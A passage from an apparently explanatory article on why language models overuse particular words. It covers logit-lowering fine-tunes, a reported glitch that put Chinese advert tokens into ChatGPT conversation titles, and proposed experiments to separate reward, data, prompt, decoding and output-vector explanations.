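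The second method, fine-tuning, lowers the logit of the token that starts a banned phrase, raises the logits of several alternatives and keeps other logits near their original values. In one run on Gemma, the unwanted tokens' logits fell by 3.93 on average and the alternatives' rose by 1.23. Together, these changes made the unwanted token about 174 times less likely relative to an alternative. The method removed 83–92% of the banned patterns with little change in writing quality.

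Their experiment on Llama 3.3 70B is the most relevant to vectors. That model deteriorated easily, so they trained only its output layer, which contains the output vectors. This removed 66% of the banned patterns and hardly affected writing quality. So changing output vectors can substantially reduce overuse in a large model that people use. But this doesn't show that the output vectors caused the overuse, and neither do the two repairs of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

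The aim was also to remove the patterns rather than restore their human frequency. A 92% cut would leave "Elara" about 6,800 times too common in Gemma, while an 84% cut would bring a construction that is 6.3 times too common down to the human rate.

All these ratios are for older models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few comparable measurements for the models available in October 2026.

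### Gambling adverts in ChatGPT titles

In one deployed case, journalists have proposed an explanation that does involve poorly trained vectors. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's conversation titles have sometimes ended in fragments of Chinese adverts for gambling or pornography. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 investigated this in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026; roughly, "Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in titles?").

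OpenAI's vocabulary since GPT-4o has contained tokens for whole advertising phrases, because spam repeats them so often. Adverts account for 68% of the four-character Chinese tokens. 爱范儿 suggests that OpenAI then removed most of this spam from the models' training text, so these tokens rarely appeared in training. When the model that writes titles fails to stop at the end of a title, it supposedly picks from a large group of tokens for which it has learned no meaning.

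The first part is plausible in theory. If a token never comes next in the training text, training only lowers its logit, more and more slowly as the token's probability falls. A thousand such tokens, each with a probability of one in ten million, would together have a 0.01% chance of appearing at a given position. That is about 100 appearances in a million titles, all of them overuse relative to the training data.

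But the article's examples partly contradict the idea that the tokens mean nothing to the model. A title about the happiness of Sisyphus ended in a phrase for "entertainment manager", and the journalists point out the link between happiness and entertainment. The spam may not have been fully removed, so the model could have learned these phrases in the normal way. Nobody has published the vectors or probabilities of these tokens, so the explanation is still a guess.

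### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what researchers would find inside a model or by changing its training.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reward | Retraining without the bonus for the word prevents the rise |
| Reused outputs | Retraining without the model-written examples that contain the word prevents the rise |
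| Prompt | The excess disappears when the same model answers the same questions without the prompt |
| Decoding | The model's next-token probabilities match the reference, and only the generated text is skewed |
| Misproportioned vectors | The model uses the word more than its data and rewards imply, and correcting the vector removes the excess |

For a word such as "goblin", researchers could start by running a model from before the rise and one from after it on the same passages. Suppose the word's output vector was (1, −3) and the hidden state (2, 1), which gives a logit of −1. After training, they are (1, −2.8) and (2, 0.8), and the logit is −0.24. Combining the new output vector with the old hidden state gives −0.8, an increase of 0.2. The old output vector with the new hidden state gives −0.4, an increase of 0.6. Most of the change would then come from the hidden state. (In a real model,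 researchers would also have to subtract the change in the logits of competing words.)

If the change is in the hidden state, researchers could look for the concept behind it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI has used on models with harmful behaviour. It begins by finding the features whose activity changes most with fine-tuning. For the goblins, these might be features for fantasy creatures or for playfulness. Steering against them would test whether they affect how often the model uses the word.

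It would also help to know whether the shift is the same in every context. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a method that learns a fixed number for each token and adds it to that token's logit. If adding such a number for "goblin" to the old model's logit reproduced the new model's probabilities on all kinds of prompts, the change would amount to a constant preference for the word. If it worked only for metaphors, the cause would more likely be a concept active in those contexts.

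Finding a changed vector wouldn't show that it was out of proportion, because the model may only be matching how often "goblin" appears in its example answers. For a model trained with rewards, the baseline is the frequency implied by the reward and the KL penalty together.

An experiment could set that reference in advance. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a design in which a model writes prose to order and secretly earns a reward for using a word such as "silver". Because the word has nothing to do with the task, any rise in its use is easy to attribute to the reward. Knowing the size of the reward and β, researchers could calculate how common "silver" should become, then check whether the model uses it more often than that and whether it also becomes more common on prompts that never earned the reward.

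The stage-by-stage comparison could use OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the models used in *Represented but misread* (2026). Their developers have released the training data and a copy of each model after each stage of later training. Researchers could count how often an overused word appears in each stage's data, measure the word's output vector and the model's hidden states before and after that stage, and then restore the earlier vector to see how much of the overuse disappears.
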